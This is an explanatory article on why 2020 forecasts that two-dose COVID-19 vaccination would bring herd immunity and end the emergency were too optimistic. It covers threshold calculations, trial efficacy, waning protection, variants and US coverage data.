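# Forecasts that two-dose vaccination would end the COVID-19 emergency, and why they were too optimistic

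## What was forecast, and what happened between 2020 and 2023

When COVID-19 vaccines first reached the public in December 2020, many health officials expected them to end the pandemic emergency within about a year. They expected most people to take a primary series, the original full course of a vaccine, which was two doses for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna products. The population would then reach herd immunity by the summer or autumn of 2021, and normal life would resume. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks without masks, closures or limits on gatherings. Harvard Gazette's *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, ‘normality’ by end of 2021* (2020) reports the forecast that Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave on 9 December 2020. He thought the United States might have enough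 herd immunity by the end of summer 2021 to approach "normality that is close to where we were before" by the end of that year. KFF Health News' *We Will Have To Keep Masking Up Through Fall 2021, Fauci Forecasts* reports that five days later he told MSNBC herd immunity could come by the end of the second quarter of 2021.

Some of the ways the forecast could fail were already apparent when Fauci made it. His first statement depended on 75 to 80 percent of Americans taking a vaccine, and his second on an efficient rollout. The trials had shown that the vaccines prevented illness, but not yet whether they stopped people from catching the virus or passing it on, so he wanted people to keep wearing masks for the time being. At another Harvard event on 9 December, George Daley, dean of the medical school, warned against "seeing vaccines as a silver bullet".

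### From the first doses to the end of the declarations

Britain was already giving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine to health workers when Fauci spoke. Canada approved it the same day, and an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) endorsed it the day after. The first American received a dose outside a trial on 14 December, according to *Data Definitions for COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* (2022), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US campaign began during the country's worst wave so far, in which reported cases peaked on 10 January 2021 at a seven-day average of 252,905 a day.

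Six months later the expectation looked sound. CDC's *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2021) for 2 July put the average at 12,514 cases a day, 95% below the January peak, and the latest weekly adult hospitalisation rate was the lowest since March 2020. But cases had begun to rise again. On 15 June CDC had classed Delta, a more transmissible variant, as a variant of concern. Delta accounted for about a quarter of US cases in the two weeks to 19 June and about 83% by late July, as Fortune (2021) reported. Fauci expected the resulting spikes to stay localised and fall far short of the three earlier waves, according to AFP's *US to miss July 4 goal of one Covid shot* (2021). The spikes did not stay localised, and total reported US deaths rose from 602,401 on 30 June to 800,939 on 15 December 2021, when Delta still made up nearly all the virus in circulation.

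The two-dose plan had not included two further developments that autumn, boosters and the Omicron variant. The United States began to offer boosters, which are doses given after the primary series to restore or broaden protection, and had recorded 57.1 million of them by 16 December. Scientists reported Omicron to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November, WHO named it on 26 November, and California identified the first confirmed US case on 1 December, according to CDC's *Interpretive Summary for December 17, 2021* (2021). Preliminary laboratory results already suggested that antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection worked much less well against it. The winter surge that followed brought 150,000 new US hospital admissions a week, according to HealthDay's *U.S. COVID hospitalizations reach record low* (2023), compared with roughly 13,000 a week in late June 2021.

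On 1 September 2022, CDC recommended an updated "bivalent" booster, which targeted both the original virus and Omicron. WHO ended its public health emergency of international concern on 5 May 2023, and the US federal emergency expired on 11 May.

### Four things that "the emergency ends" can mean

The phrase can mean that transmission stops, that deaths fall to a level people will tolerate, that governments lift restrictions, or that a legal declaration lapses. In a short outbreak all four might happen within weeks of one another, but in the COVID-19 pandemic three of them happened months or years apart, and the fourth has no date.

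Transmission did not stop. In June 2021 AFP quoted "the ultimate goal of crushing the outbreak completely in the United States", but by May 2023 nobody in authority was proposing that. WHO (2023) said it ended the emergency because deaths and hospital admissions had fallen and immunity from infection, vaccination or both was high. The committee that advised WHO to end it no longer considered COVID-19 an unusual or unexpected event, though it expected the virus to keep circulating widely and evolving.

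Deaths do not give a single date for the end of the emergency. The United States was recording an average of 206 COVID-19 deaths a day at the end of June 2021 and 1,180 a day by mid-December. In the week ending 6 May 2023 it recorded 1,109, or about 158 a day, according to MDedge's *CDC cuts back hospital data reporting on COVID*. Late reports tend to raise the counts for the most recent weeks, so the comparison is rough, but the death rate when the country let its emergency lapse was perhaps a quarter below the rate at the end of June 2021. Measured by deaths, the emergency had very nearly ended on schedule in mid-2021, but it then started again. Of the 1,128,903 deaths that CDC had counted by 10 May 2023, some 526,000, or 47%, came after 30 June 2021.

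Governments lifted and reimposed restrictions at different times in different places. On 4 July 2021 President Joe Biden announced "a summer of joy". Flaherty and Kolinovsky (2021) reported in *Biden misses July 4 vaccine target* that by the day before, Los Angeles and St Louis were urging vaccinated residents to wear masks again. Normal life later returned in most countries before the emergency declarations ended. Gumbrecht, Howard and McPhillips, in *WHO says Covid-19 is no longer a global health emergency*, quote WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying on 5 May 2023 that the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year and that most countries had already gone back to life as they knew it. WHO was still asking governments that week to continue lifting travel measures. In a Gallup survey of March 2023, summarised in Washington Examiner's *COVID-19 vaccines*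 (2023), only 49% of Americans thought the pandemic was over.

In the legal sense, the emergency ended on exact dates, but administrative decisions set them. New Hampshire ended its emergency declaration in May 2021, two years before the federal one lapsed. Fortune (2023) described the federal decision as both a scientific and a political judgment. According to the US health department (HHS, 2023), the powers and waivers that expired on 11 May included certain Medicare and Medicaid flexibilities, the authority to make laboratories report test results, and the rule that private insurers pay for tests. The emergency authorisations that the FDA had used to allow many COVID-19 products on to the market stayed in force.

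How wrong the forecasts were depends on what is meant by the end of the emergency. In December 2020, Fauci predicted that herd immunity would hold down transmission and that normal life would follow. His forecast was about sixteen months too early if the end is taken to be May 2023, when the emergency declaration lapsed, but he had not forecast that lapse. The delay was shorter if the end is taken to be the return of ordinary life, which varied by country. His larger error was about how this would happen, since ordinary life returned while the virus was still spreading.

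### Forecasts, conditional forecasts, scenarios and targets

People who say that the experts "predicted" an end to the pandemic in 2021 often run together statements of quite different kinds.

In June 2021 Jeff Zients, who coordinated the White House response, conceded that the country would not have 160 million people fully vaccinated by 4 July, but said it would get there no later than mid-July, according to CIDRAP's *White House*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. His forecast was correct. Calculated Risk (2021), an economics blog that followed the CDC figures daily, showed 159.3 million on 11 July and 161.2 million on 18 July.

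Fauci forecast that life would be close to normal by the end of 2021 if 75 to 80 percent of the population took the vaccine, efficiently, over the second quarter. On 1 July, CDC counted 47.0% of the population as fully vaccinated. The condition was not met, so strictly speaking the outcome cannot refute the forecast. But the forecast still deserves some criticism, because naming a condition and a timetable in public suggests that both are within reach, and the timetable was not.

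A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, without predicting whether they will. Fauci gave an informal one alongside his forecast when he said that with only 40 to 50 percent vaccinated, it could take a very long time to reach herd immunity. This was the low scenario, and his forecast served as the high one. By December 2021, 61 percent were fully vaccinated, so the two scenarios had bracketed the actual figure, meaning that their assumptions covered a wide enough range to include it. This doesn't show whether the consequences drawn from either assumption were correct.

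A target is the level an authority aims to reach, not necessarily the level it expects. In December 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, said that the Trump administration was aiming to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the month. The CDC's final update of the year showed 2.8 million (Hughes, 2020, *Trump admin well short of goal to give COVID-19 vaccine to 20M*). Andy Slavitt, who had advised the Biden White House on the pandemic, told CBS News that leaders set such goals because they "force you and everybody to get very, very focused". If that is the purpose of a target, one that an authority is sure to hit does little to focus effort, and a miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting.

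Biden's target was for 70% of adults to have received at least one dose by 4 July 2021. Three days before the deadline, a CNBC analysis summarised by KFF Health News extrapolated from the current pace of vaccination and forecast about 67%. The outcome was 67%. Forecasting three days ahead was not difficult, but the result shows that a published goal can differ from what the data already imply.

### Coverage, and the share of whom

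Coverage is the share of a stated population that has received a stated number of doses. It differs from uptake, people's acceptance of a vaccine that is available to them, because coverage also depends on supply and eligibility. Coverage can differ a good deal depending on the population used. On 1 July 2021, CDC reported one-dose coverage of 66.7% among adults (about 172 million of 258 million) and 54.6% among the whole population (181 million of 332 million). The second figure is lower because including children adds about 74 million people to the denominator but only about 9 million to the numerator, since no vaccine was yet available to children under 12.

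Herd immunity depends on coverage of the whole population, because children also catch and spread the virus. If Biden had met his target of 70% of adults by 4 July, about 57% of the whole population would have had at least one dose, and fewer would have had two. Fauci's figure of 75 to 80% referred to the whole population. A reader who saw "70%" in one headline and "75%" in another could easily have thought that the country was close to herd immunity. Coverage also looked higher when younger adults were left out. In June, as the country fell behind on the adult target, the White House pointed out that people aged 30 and over had already reached 70%.

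The table shows the CDC count over the course of the campaign. The figure for the end of 2020 comes from Hughes, those for 4 July 2021 from Fox News, and those for December 2021 from Business Insider. The May 2023 figures come from CDC's *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* (2023), except the primary-series figure, which comes from the Washington Examiner. Percentages are of the whole population unless otherwise stated in the column.

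| Date of count | At least one dose | Adults with at least one dose | Primary series complete | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 2.8 million (0.8%) | about 1% | almost none | not yet offered |
| 4 July 2021 | 182 million (54.9%) | 67% | 157 million (47.3%) | not yet offered |
| 18 December 2021 | 240.8 million (72.5%) | 84.7% (16 December) | 203.5 million (61.3%) | 58.2 million (17.5%) |
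| 10 May 2023 | 270.2 million (81.4%) | 92.3% | 231 million (69.5%) | 56.4 million (17.0%), updated booster only |

The first-dose figures are somewhat too high because CDC could not always link one person's doses and recorded some later doses as first doses. The earlier booster entry covers people who had taken any booster by December 2021, while the later one covers only those who took the updated version available from September 2022, so the two entries do not show a decline.

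Even with those cautions, how optimistic the forecasts look depends on the column. One-dose coverage of adults passed the 70% target within weeks of the deadline and eventually rose above 90%. The updated booster reached about one person in six, and only 43.3% of those over 65, the group at greatest risk, according to figures Link-Gelles (2023) of CDC presented to the FDA. The share of the population with at least one dose passed Fauci's 75% only after the end of 2021, when he had hoped life would be back to normal. The share with a completed primary series was still below 75% when CDC stopped updating the figures.

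## How the herd immunity threshold was calculated, and why it moved

Percentages like Fauci's 75 to 80 came from a short calculation that epidemiologists had known for about fifty years. Its two inputs are how readily the virus spreads and how much the vaccine reduces that spread. With values common in December 2020, a country needed to vaccinate about 70% of its population. The United States had nearly reached that level by May 2023, but by then both the virus and the vaccine's protection had changed. With values closer to the Delta variant's, the same calculation gives a threshold above 100%.

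### From one case to a threshold

The calculation starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three, those three to nine, and those nine to 27. If two of every three people whom a case would have infected are immune, each case leads to only one more and the epidemic stays the same size, and if more than two thirds of people are immune, it shrinks.

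When a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R0 × (1 − p) others. The herd immunity threshold is the value of p at which this number equals 1, which is p = 1 − 1/R0. It is 50% for an R0 of 2, 67% for 3, 75% for 4 and 90% for 10. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) traces the theorem to papers from 1970 and 1975. For COVID-19, *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Piraveenan, Sawleshwarkar and colleagues, 2020) gave 2.5 to 3.0 as the best estimates of R0, which put the threshold at 60 to 67%.

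That is the share of people who must be immune, and a vaccine does not make everyone who takes it immune. Let E be the proportion by which vaccination cuts transmission to and from the people who receive it. Vaccinating a share c of the population then reduces transmission by E × c, so the coverage needed is the threshold divided by E:

(1 − 1/R0) / E

With an R0 of 3 and an E of 0.95, the vaccination threshold is 70%. If E is only 0.70, the threshold rises to 95%. If R0 is also 6, it rises to 119%, which is impossible. Fine and colleagues had explained in 2011 that when E is smaller than 1 − 1/R0, a vaccine cannot eliminate an infection even if everyone takes it.

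The calculation is simple because it assumes that people mix at random, that vaccinated people are spread randomly among them, that immunity lasts, and that the virus does not change during the vaccination campaign. None of these assumptions held for COVID-19, but some of the departures mattered more than others, and one works in the forecasters' favour.

### What E has to measure

The two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, had shown an efficacy of about 95% in their trials, but that figure measured protection against symptomatic illness, and the formula needs a vaccine's effect on transmission. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, explained the difference in December 2020. A vaccine can prevent infection, prevent symptoms in people who do get infected, and make those people less infectious to others. A trial that counts symptomatic cases measures only the first two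 effects, and measures them together. The 95% was therefore consistent with a vaccine that blocked 95% of infections, but also with one that blocked no infections and spared 95% of infected people their symptoms.

Symptoms affect herd immunity only through their effect on infectiousness. If S is the reduction in a vaccinated person's chance of infection, and I is the reduction in infectiousness among vaccinated people who still get infected, then the overall reduction in transmission is E = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − I). A vaccine that halved infections and made the remaining ones 40% less infectious would have an E of 0.70, regardless of how well it prevented illness.

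Lipsitch first assumed an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that cut infection by 90%, and calculated that 74% of the population would need the vaccine, close to the figures then in the news. He then argued that both assumptions were probably too optimistic. He guessed that the vaccines would cut transmission by 50 to 70%, but stressed that the true figure could be higher or lower. If he was right, and if R0 was 3 or more in many places, achievable coverage might not be enough on its own to stop sustained transmission. With his guess and a threshold of 67%, between 96% and 134% of the population would need the vaccine, according to a column in Asharq Al-Awsat, which described that range as "implausible to impossible". The two-dose plan was therefore already doubtful for the original virus, before Delta spread.

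SPI-M-O, the committee that coordinated epidemic modelling for the UK government, reached a similar view in a paper dated 9 December, the day Fauci gave his forecast at Harvard. *Insights from early vaccination modelling* (2020) took R0 to be 2.7 to 3.0, so 60 to 70% of people would have to be immune. It then considered a seemingly very good result, in which 75% of adults take a vaccine that reduces transmission by 75%. Adults were 79% of the population, so transmission would fall by 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.79, or 44%, and each case would still infect about 1.5 to 1.7 others. Even when the modelling teams also allowed for some immunity from infections in 2020, Imperial College London's model showed a substantial resurgence after a full return to pre-pandemic behaviour, while the University of Warwick's showed a very small one.

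If only adults are vaccinated, covering 70% of the whole population means vaccinating about 89% of adults in Britain and 90% in the United States. Chatham House's *A Dose of Realism on a COVID-19 Vaccine Strategy* (2020) had already argued in October, before any trial result was public, that a country can protect its population only if coverage multiplied by efficacy is high across all ages. It also argued that Britain's plan to vaccinate the groups at risk would protect individuals but not interrupt transmission.

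### How much was uptake, and how much biology?

The coverage formula shows only whether a plan can work. The effective reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects, shows how badly a plan fails at a given coverage. If vaccination is the only source of immunity and nobody takes precautions, this number equals R0 × (1 − E × c).

The table gives the result for two levels of coverage. The lower, 61%, is the share of Americans who had completed the primary series in mid-December 2021. The higher, 80%, is the top of the range that Fauci's forecast depended on. An epidemic grows when the result is above 1.

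| R0 | E | Coverage needed | Cases per case at 61% coverage | Cases per case at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 95% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 88% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 119% | 3.4 | 2.6 |

In the top row, the outcome depends on uptake: the epidemic dies away at 80% coverage and grows slowly at 61%. Anyone who accepted those inputs was right to see persuading people and delivering doses as the main obstacles. In the bottom row, which represents a variant like Delta, the epidemic grows quickly at either level. If the United States had fully met Fauci's condition, each case would still have infected 2.6 others, instead of 3.4. Even with universal coverage, each case would have infected 1.8.

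The middle rows show that the weaker vaccine effect raised transmission nearly as much as the faster-spreading virus did. At 80% coverage, doubling R0 doubles the number of people each case infects, from 0.72 to 1.4. Lowering E from 0.95 to 0.70 raises it from 0.72 to 1.3 with R0 unchanged. E matters more as coverage rises, because the vaccine's incomplete protection applies to more people. A forecast that assumes nearly everyone is vaccinated therefore depends more on an accurate value of E than one that assumes half are.

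These inputs are illustrative rather than measured. The R0 values follow the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *The elusive notion of herd immunity*, which gives about 3 for the original strains and 6 or higher for Delta. In *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, Anderson, Vegvari and colleagues (2021) gave a wider range of 2 to 4 for the ancestral virus, and thought that Delta's R0 was at least double the highest value measured for earlier variants. The 0.70 is the upper end of a guess Lipsitch made before Delta spread. R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus, so no single value is correct everywhere.

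The largest omission is past infection. If some people are fully immune because they have had the virus, and they are spread evenly among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated, the number of people each case infects falls in proportion to their share of the population. In the top row, at 61% coverage, that number drops below 1 once about 21% of the population has this immunity. Earlier infections might well have made up for the disappointing uptake if the original inputs had held. In the bottom row, 71% of the population would need this immunity at the lower coverage and 62% at the higher. A population could reach that level only after very many more infections, which the vaccines were supposed to prevent. These figures also overstate the protection from past infection, because people can catch the virus twice.

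For the same reason, the 3.4 describes a population without past infections that goes back to living as it did in 2019. It does not estimate what was happening in America in December 2021, when many people had already been infected and some were still taking precautions.

### Immunity that fades and a virus that changes

Waning can undo herd immunity without any new variant. In the most favourable case in the table, R0 is 3, E is 0.95 and coverage is 80%. If a third of the vaccinated people lose their protection against infection, the average E falls to 0.63 and each case infects about 1.5 others, so the epidemic returns. Fine and colleagues had noted that waning requires either higher coverage or regular boosters.

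There were reasons to expect protection against infection to fade. Lipsitch pointed out that antibody levels normally fall in the months after vaccination. He added that with some other vaccines, preventing infection in the nose and throat takes a higher level of antibody than preventing disease, so protection against infection may well be lost first. Anderson and colleagues reported that people often catch the four seasonal coronaviruses again from twelve months after an infection, and occasionally after six, and that protection typically lasts one to three years. Two doses could produce lasting herd immunity only if immunity to the new coronavirus outlasted immunity to the seasonal ones, or if the vaccines protected people for longer than infection does.

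The assumption of a fixed virus was also weak, because the virus evolves in proportion to the number of infections in the world, as Anderson and colleagues observed. A country's threshold therefore depends partly on infections in other countries. On 20 August 2021, 32.2% of the world's population had received at least one dose, but only 1.3% of people in low-income countries had. Even if a rich country vaccinated its own people quickly, a variant from elsewhere could raise the coverage it needed. Forecasters could not have known that Delta would arise or when, but they could have known that a variant like it was possible. Lipsitch listed both a more transmissible virus and one that partly escapes the vaccine among the risks.

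### Uneven mixing and clustered refusal

Herd immunity can be easier to reach because people do not mix at random. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, modeled six age groups using contact rates from a survey. Within each age group, half the people had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half that number, and a quarter had twice that number. They simulated an epidemic under precautions until it ended, lifted the precautions, and looked for the smallest share of the population that had to be infected to prevent a second wave.

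With an R0 of 2.5, the standard formula gives a herd immunity threshold of 60%, but the model by Britton and colleagues gave 43%. Most of the reduction came from differences in how socially active people are, which lowered the threshold to 46% on their own, while age structure alone lowered it only to 56%. The most active people tend to catch the virus first, and their immunity blocks the most transmission. By the time the modelled population reached the threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had been infected, against 15% of the least active people over 60. Britton and colleagues described the 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate, and said that their choice of activity levels was arbitrary.

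The lower threshold applies to immunity from infection, so it should not be used to reduce a vaccination target. A vaccine given at random still has to reach the standard threshold, and the actual campaigns were not random. They began with older people, which was the right way to prevent deaths, but the oldest group has the fewest contacts in the model of Britton and colleagues. If younger people do most of the spreading, as SPI-M-O noted, a campaign that starts with older people takes longer to slow an epidemic.

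A campaign could in principle reach herd immunity with fewer vaccinations by targeting the people who spread the virus most. Fine and colleagues gave the example of a population with two groups, in which each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R0 is 5, so the standard threshold is 80%. Yet vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would prevent outbreaks, and if that group were half of the population, this would mean vaccinating only 40% of everyone. High-risk people would be difficult to find and persuade, however, since those at greatest risk may also be the least likely to get vaccinated. Uneven mixing also makes R0 higher than it would be if everybody behaved like the average person, because the best-connected groups dominate transmission.

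Clustered vaccine refusal raises the threshold, the opposite of what happens when immunity is concentrated among the most sociable people. Suppose again that the inputs are favourable and national coverage is 80%, but that a tenth of the population mixes only among itself and 30% of that group is vaccinated. Coverage in the rest of the population is then 86%, and each case there infects an average of 0.56 others. Inside the group each case infects about 2.1, so the group has an epidemic even though national coverage is above the calculated threshold. Vaccinating more people elsewhere would not help, because coverage inside the group would still be too low. Real communities are not this isolated, but clustering tends to have the same effect wherever people who refuse a vaccine live with or near others who refuse it. SPI-M-O warned in a footnote that the threshold would be higher if willingness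 to be vaccinated ran in households, or if the people most likely to transmit the virus were less likely to come forward.

### The case against a fixed target

Epidemiologists had objected to treating the threshold as a target long before COVID-19. John Fox and others argued in 1971, a year after the theorem was first stated, that real populations vary too much for simple thresholds to guide public health. Forty years later, Fine and colleagues advised that people who run vaccination programmes "must be wary of target thresholds". They suggested aiming for 100% coverage with every recommended dose. They knew that no programme achieves this, but hoped that trying would take coverage past the real threshold, whatever it was.

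Vaccine coverage also depends on the course of the epidemic. As coverage nears the threshold, unvaccinated people face less risk and so have less to gain from a dose. Game theorists have modelled this as free-riding. Piraveenan and colleagues cited research suggesting that people who copy one another's choices will not usually keep a society at herd immunity for long, and some evidence that a more effective vaccine can lower uptake for the same reason. It is unclear how far this describes the people who declined COVID-19 vaccines, since the virus never became rare enough for free-riding to look safe for long.

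The 70% figure nevertheless persisted. WHO proposed it as a vaccination goal for every country by mid-2022, as Plans-Rubió (2022) reported in *Percentages of Vaccination Coverage Required to Establish Herd Immunity against SARS-CoV-2*, which calculates the coverage needed for R0 values up to 10. Reaching 70% can be worthwhile for the deaths it prevents, but even a vaccine that stopped all transmission could not achieve herd immunity at that coverage against a virus with an R0 above 3.3. *Effectiveness of Adapted COVID-19 Vaccines and Ability to Establish Herd Immunity* calculates how effective an updated vaccine would have to be against later variants, for R0 values from 6 to 12. By its formula, with 95% of people vaccinated, the vaccine would have to be 88% effective at an R0 of 6 and 96% effective at an R0 of 12.

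Some of those who doubted the threshold in December 2020 described another way out of the emergency. Lipsitch thought many countries would most likely return to a more normal life by vaccinating the people at greatest risk of severe illness, while the virus kept circulating at a reduced level. SPI-M-O also said that very high coverage, especially among the vulnerable, would let the government ease restrictions gradually, and that the wave that followed would be much smaller than those of 2020. Chatham House had criticised a similar approach as settling for individual protection. These accounts described the return to ordinary life more accurately than the forecasts of herd immunity did.

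### Fauci's revised view in 2022

In March 2022, Fauci and two colleagues at his institute wrote in *The Concept of Classical Herd Immunity May Not Apply to COVID-19* that classical herd immunity, the kind that leads to eliminating or eradicating a disease, was "almost certainly" out of reach (Morens, Folkers and Fauci, 2022).

Morens and colleagues compare COVID-19 with measles and polio, for which the concept of herd immunity works fairly well. The measles and polio viruses change little, and infection or vaccination protects people for a long time. In British primary schools between 1904 and 1907, measles broke out in classrooms where fewer than 70% of children were immune, and outbreaks tended to end or not to start where 85% were. The virus that causes COVID-19 keeps producing variants that escape earlier immunity, and neither infection nor vaccination seems to give most people prolonged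 protection against it. It also spreads from people without symptoms, who have no reason to stay at home. Measles, smallpox and rubella viruses go through a marked phase in the bloodstream, which exposes them to the whole immune system, but the COVID-19 virus appears largely not to. Public resistance to vaccines and masks was also substantial.

They thought influenza was a better guide. Descendants of the 1918 virus were still causing seasonal outbreaks 104 years later, after more than eighty years of work on vaccines. They noted that even measles had caused outbreaks in the United States while national immunity was above the supposed threshold, because the virus reached pockets of unvaccinated people.

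Much of this was known when Fauci made his forecast. Scientists had been studying influenza for decades, and he had said in December 2020 that the vaccines might not stop transmission. Over the following fifteen months, scientists gained evidence that variants would keep arriving and that protection against infection would not last. The 2022 paper also uses a stricter standard than the forecast did, which is elimination of the virus. A country can have falling cases for a season, and a normal summer, without eliminating the virus, so the failure to eliminate it does not by itself prove the forecast wrong. But the forecast did require the effective reproduction number to stay below 1 after people dropped their precautions, and the same obstacles made that difficult.

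Morens and colleagues were optimistic that countries could hold down community spread without the disruption of the previous two years. Their reasons were that most people had some immunity after two years of infections and more than a year of vaccination and boosters, and that doctors had antiviral drugs, monoclonal antibodies and plentiful tests. They called for boosters, updated vaccines where needed, continued use of measures other than drugs and vaccines, and research on vaccines that would work against many variants at once. They said the aim should be "optimizing population protection without prohibitive restrictions on our daily lives". This aim includes no percentage or date, so it is much harder to score than the forecast it replaced.

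## What vaccine trials measured, and what protection proved to be in use

In November 2020, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna announced the main results of two large trials, which showed an efficacy of about 95% against illness and made herd immunity look attainable. The companies had designed the trials to show regulators whether two doses prevent illness, so the results provided forecasters with very little evidence about transmission or how long protection would last.

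### The two pivotal trials

Pfizer and BioNTech randomised 43,548 people aged 16 or over at 152 sites in six countries, most of them in the United States. Half were assigned two doses of vaccine 21 days apart, and half two injections of salt water. Participants counted as cases if they developed at least one listed symptom, such as fever, cough or loss of taste or smell, and then tested positive for the virus. The main analysis included only illnesses that began at least seven days after the second dose.

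Moderna's trial was similar but defined a case somewhat more strictly. According to a briefing for the FDA's vaccine advisers (FDA, 2020), Moderna randomised 30,418 adults at 99 American sites, gave the doses 28 days apart, and started counting cases 14 days after the second. A case required a positive test and either two general symptoms, such as fever and headache, or one respiratory sign, such as a cough or pneumonia.

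In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19. Researchers observed the two groups for almost the same total time, 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so the illness rates were 3.6 and 72.9 per 1,000 person-years. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in the illness rate, which here is 1 − 3.6/72.9, or 95%. Moderna's trial had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. Baden, El Sahly and Essink (2021) reported the rates as 3.3 and 56.5 per 1,000 person-years in *Efficacy and safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*, which gives an efficacy of 94.1%. The 95% intervals ran from about 90 to 98% for Pfizer-BioNTech and from 89 to 97% for Moderna, so chance was not a serious concern. For people aged 65 and over in Moderna's trial, the estimate was lower and much less certain, at 86% with an interval from 61 to 96%.

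An efficacy of 95% means that the rate of illness was 95% lower in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group, not that 5% of vaccinated people fell ill. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, fewer than 1% of even the placebo group fell ill. The trial's estimate was precise, but it covered only a short period, with participants observed for an average of about 46 days each.

Both counts also depend on laboratory confirmation. FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* reports another 3,410 suspected cases in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial that no test confirmed, 1,594 in the vaccine group and 1,816 in the placebo group. It is very unlikely that all of them were COVID-19, which would have put efficacy below 20%. Fever, cough and fatigue have many causes, and the vaccine itself causes some of these symptoms for a day or two. In the week after an injection, the vaccine group had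 more suspected cases than the placebo group, 409 against 287. Results from mass vaccination a few months later also rule out efficacy that low.

### The protection that herd immunity needs

E in the coverage formula depends only on how well a vaccine prevents infection and how much less infectious it makes people who still become infected. Protection against severe disease is a separate effect that reduces hospital admissions during a wave but does little to reduce the number of infections.

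The FDA told its advisers in December 2020 that data on symptomless infection and transmission were limited for both vaccines. It thought that high efficacy against illness might reduce transmission if enough people took the vaccine. But there could be "significant continued transmission" if a vaccine worked less well against symptomless infection and people also wore masks less and met more often. The FDA also said that nobody could yet assess protection beyond two months. It was also unclear whether the results would hold if the virus became more infectious or if mutations changed its spike protein, the part the vaccines teach the immune system to recognise.

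*Global control of COVID-19* (Eslava-Schmalbach, Rosero and Garzón-Orjuela, 2021) used a clinical efficacy of 90% to calculate that herd immunity would require 62% vaccination coverage if the reproduction number were 3 and 10% of the population were already immune. The paper also warned that evidence on transmission was scarce and that effectiveness in the community could be lower. With Lipsitch's guess that vaccination cut transmission by 50 to 70%, the same calculation gives a required coverage of between 81% and 113%.

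An early result hinted that the true value might be at the favourable end. Moderna's *mRNA-1273 Sponsor Briefing Document Addendum* (2020) reports that swabs taken just before the second dose found the virus in 14 people without symptoms in the vaccine group and 38 in the placebo group, a reduction of about 63%. A single swab detects only people who are carrying the virus that day, so the evidence was weak, but it suggested that the vaccine did more than prevent symptoms.

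El Sahly and Baden (2021) provided firmer evidence from Moderna's trial, with data up to 26 March 2021 and a median follow-up of 5.3 months. Efficacy was 93.2% against illness, 98.2% against severe disease and 63.0% against symptomless infection. Together, symptomatic and symptomless infections numbered 269 in the vaccine group and 1,242 in the placebo group, a reduction of about 78%. Four fifths of the infections in the vaccine group caused no symptoms, compared with two fifths in the placebo group. The vaccine therefore prevented most infections and made many of the rest symptomless, so the 93.2% figure overstated its effect on infection.

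With an R0 of 3, a 78% cut in infection would by itself require about 85% of the whole population to take the vaccine. The requirement falls if people without symptoms are less infectious. In *Predicting the effects of waning vaccine immunity against COVID-19*, Truszkowska, Zino and colleagues (2022) modelled an American town and assumed that people with symptoms are twice as likely to pass the virus on as people without them. On that assumption, the Moderna counts imply an E of about 84% and a coverage requirement of 80%, the top of the range in Fauci's forecast. The calculation is rough, partly because many of the symptomless infections were found by testing blood for antibodies. The result is too favourable if vaccinated people make fewer of those antibodies when infected. Even so, the vaccine did better against the virus of 2020, over five months, than Lipsitch had guessed. The forecasters'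 assumption about transmission was untested when they made it, but turned out to be only moderately wrong for the virus they had in mind.

### Effectiveness in 2021, before and after Delta

The first results from mass vaccination looked as good as those from the trials. *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people during Israel's campaign and estimated that two Pfizer-BioNTech doses were 92 to 94% effective against documented infection and symptomatic illness, and 87% effective against hospital admission. Those estimates covered the weeks just after the second dose, before Delta reached Israel.

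The first widely noticed sign in the United States that many vaccinated people could still be infected was an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, after crowded summer events in July 2021. CDC investigators identified 469 cases among Massachusetts residents, of whom 346 (74%) were fully vaccinated. Delta accounted for about 90% of sequenced samples. Five people were hospitalized, four of them fully vaccinated, and nobody died. Tests found similar amounts of viral genetic material in vaccinated and unvaccinated infected people.

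The 74% cannot show how effective the vaccines were unless we know what share of the people exposed were vaccinated, though many people took it to mean that the vaccines had stopped working. The case counts would imply an effectiveness of about 85% if 95% of those at the events had completed a primary series, 69% if 90% had, and 30% if 80% had. Investigators did not know the true share. Coverage among eligible residents of the state was 69%, but the people who travelled to these events may have been vaccinated at a different rate.

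The finding about viral material mattered more for herd immunity, because it suggested that vaccinated people who caught Delta might be about as infectious as unvaccinated people who caught it. That evidence was also limited, since the tests detect viral fragments whether or not the virus can still infect anyone, and a single test does not show how quickly the virus clears. Still, the outbreak showed that Delta could spread widely in a highly vaccinated crowd, which a forecast of herd immunity at 75 to 80% coverage had not allowed for.

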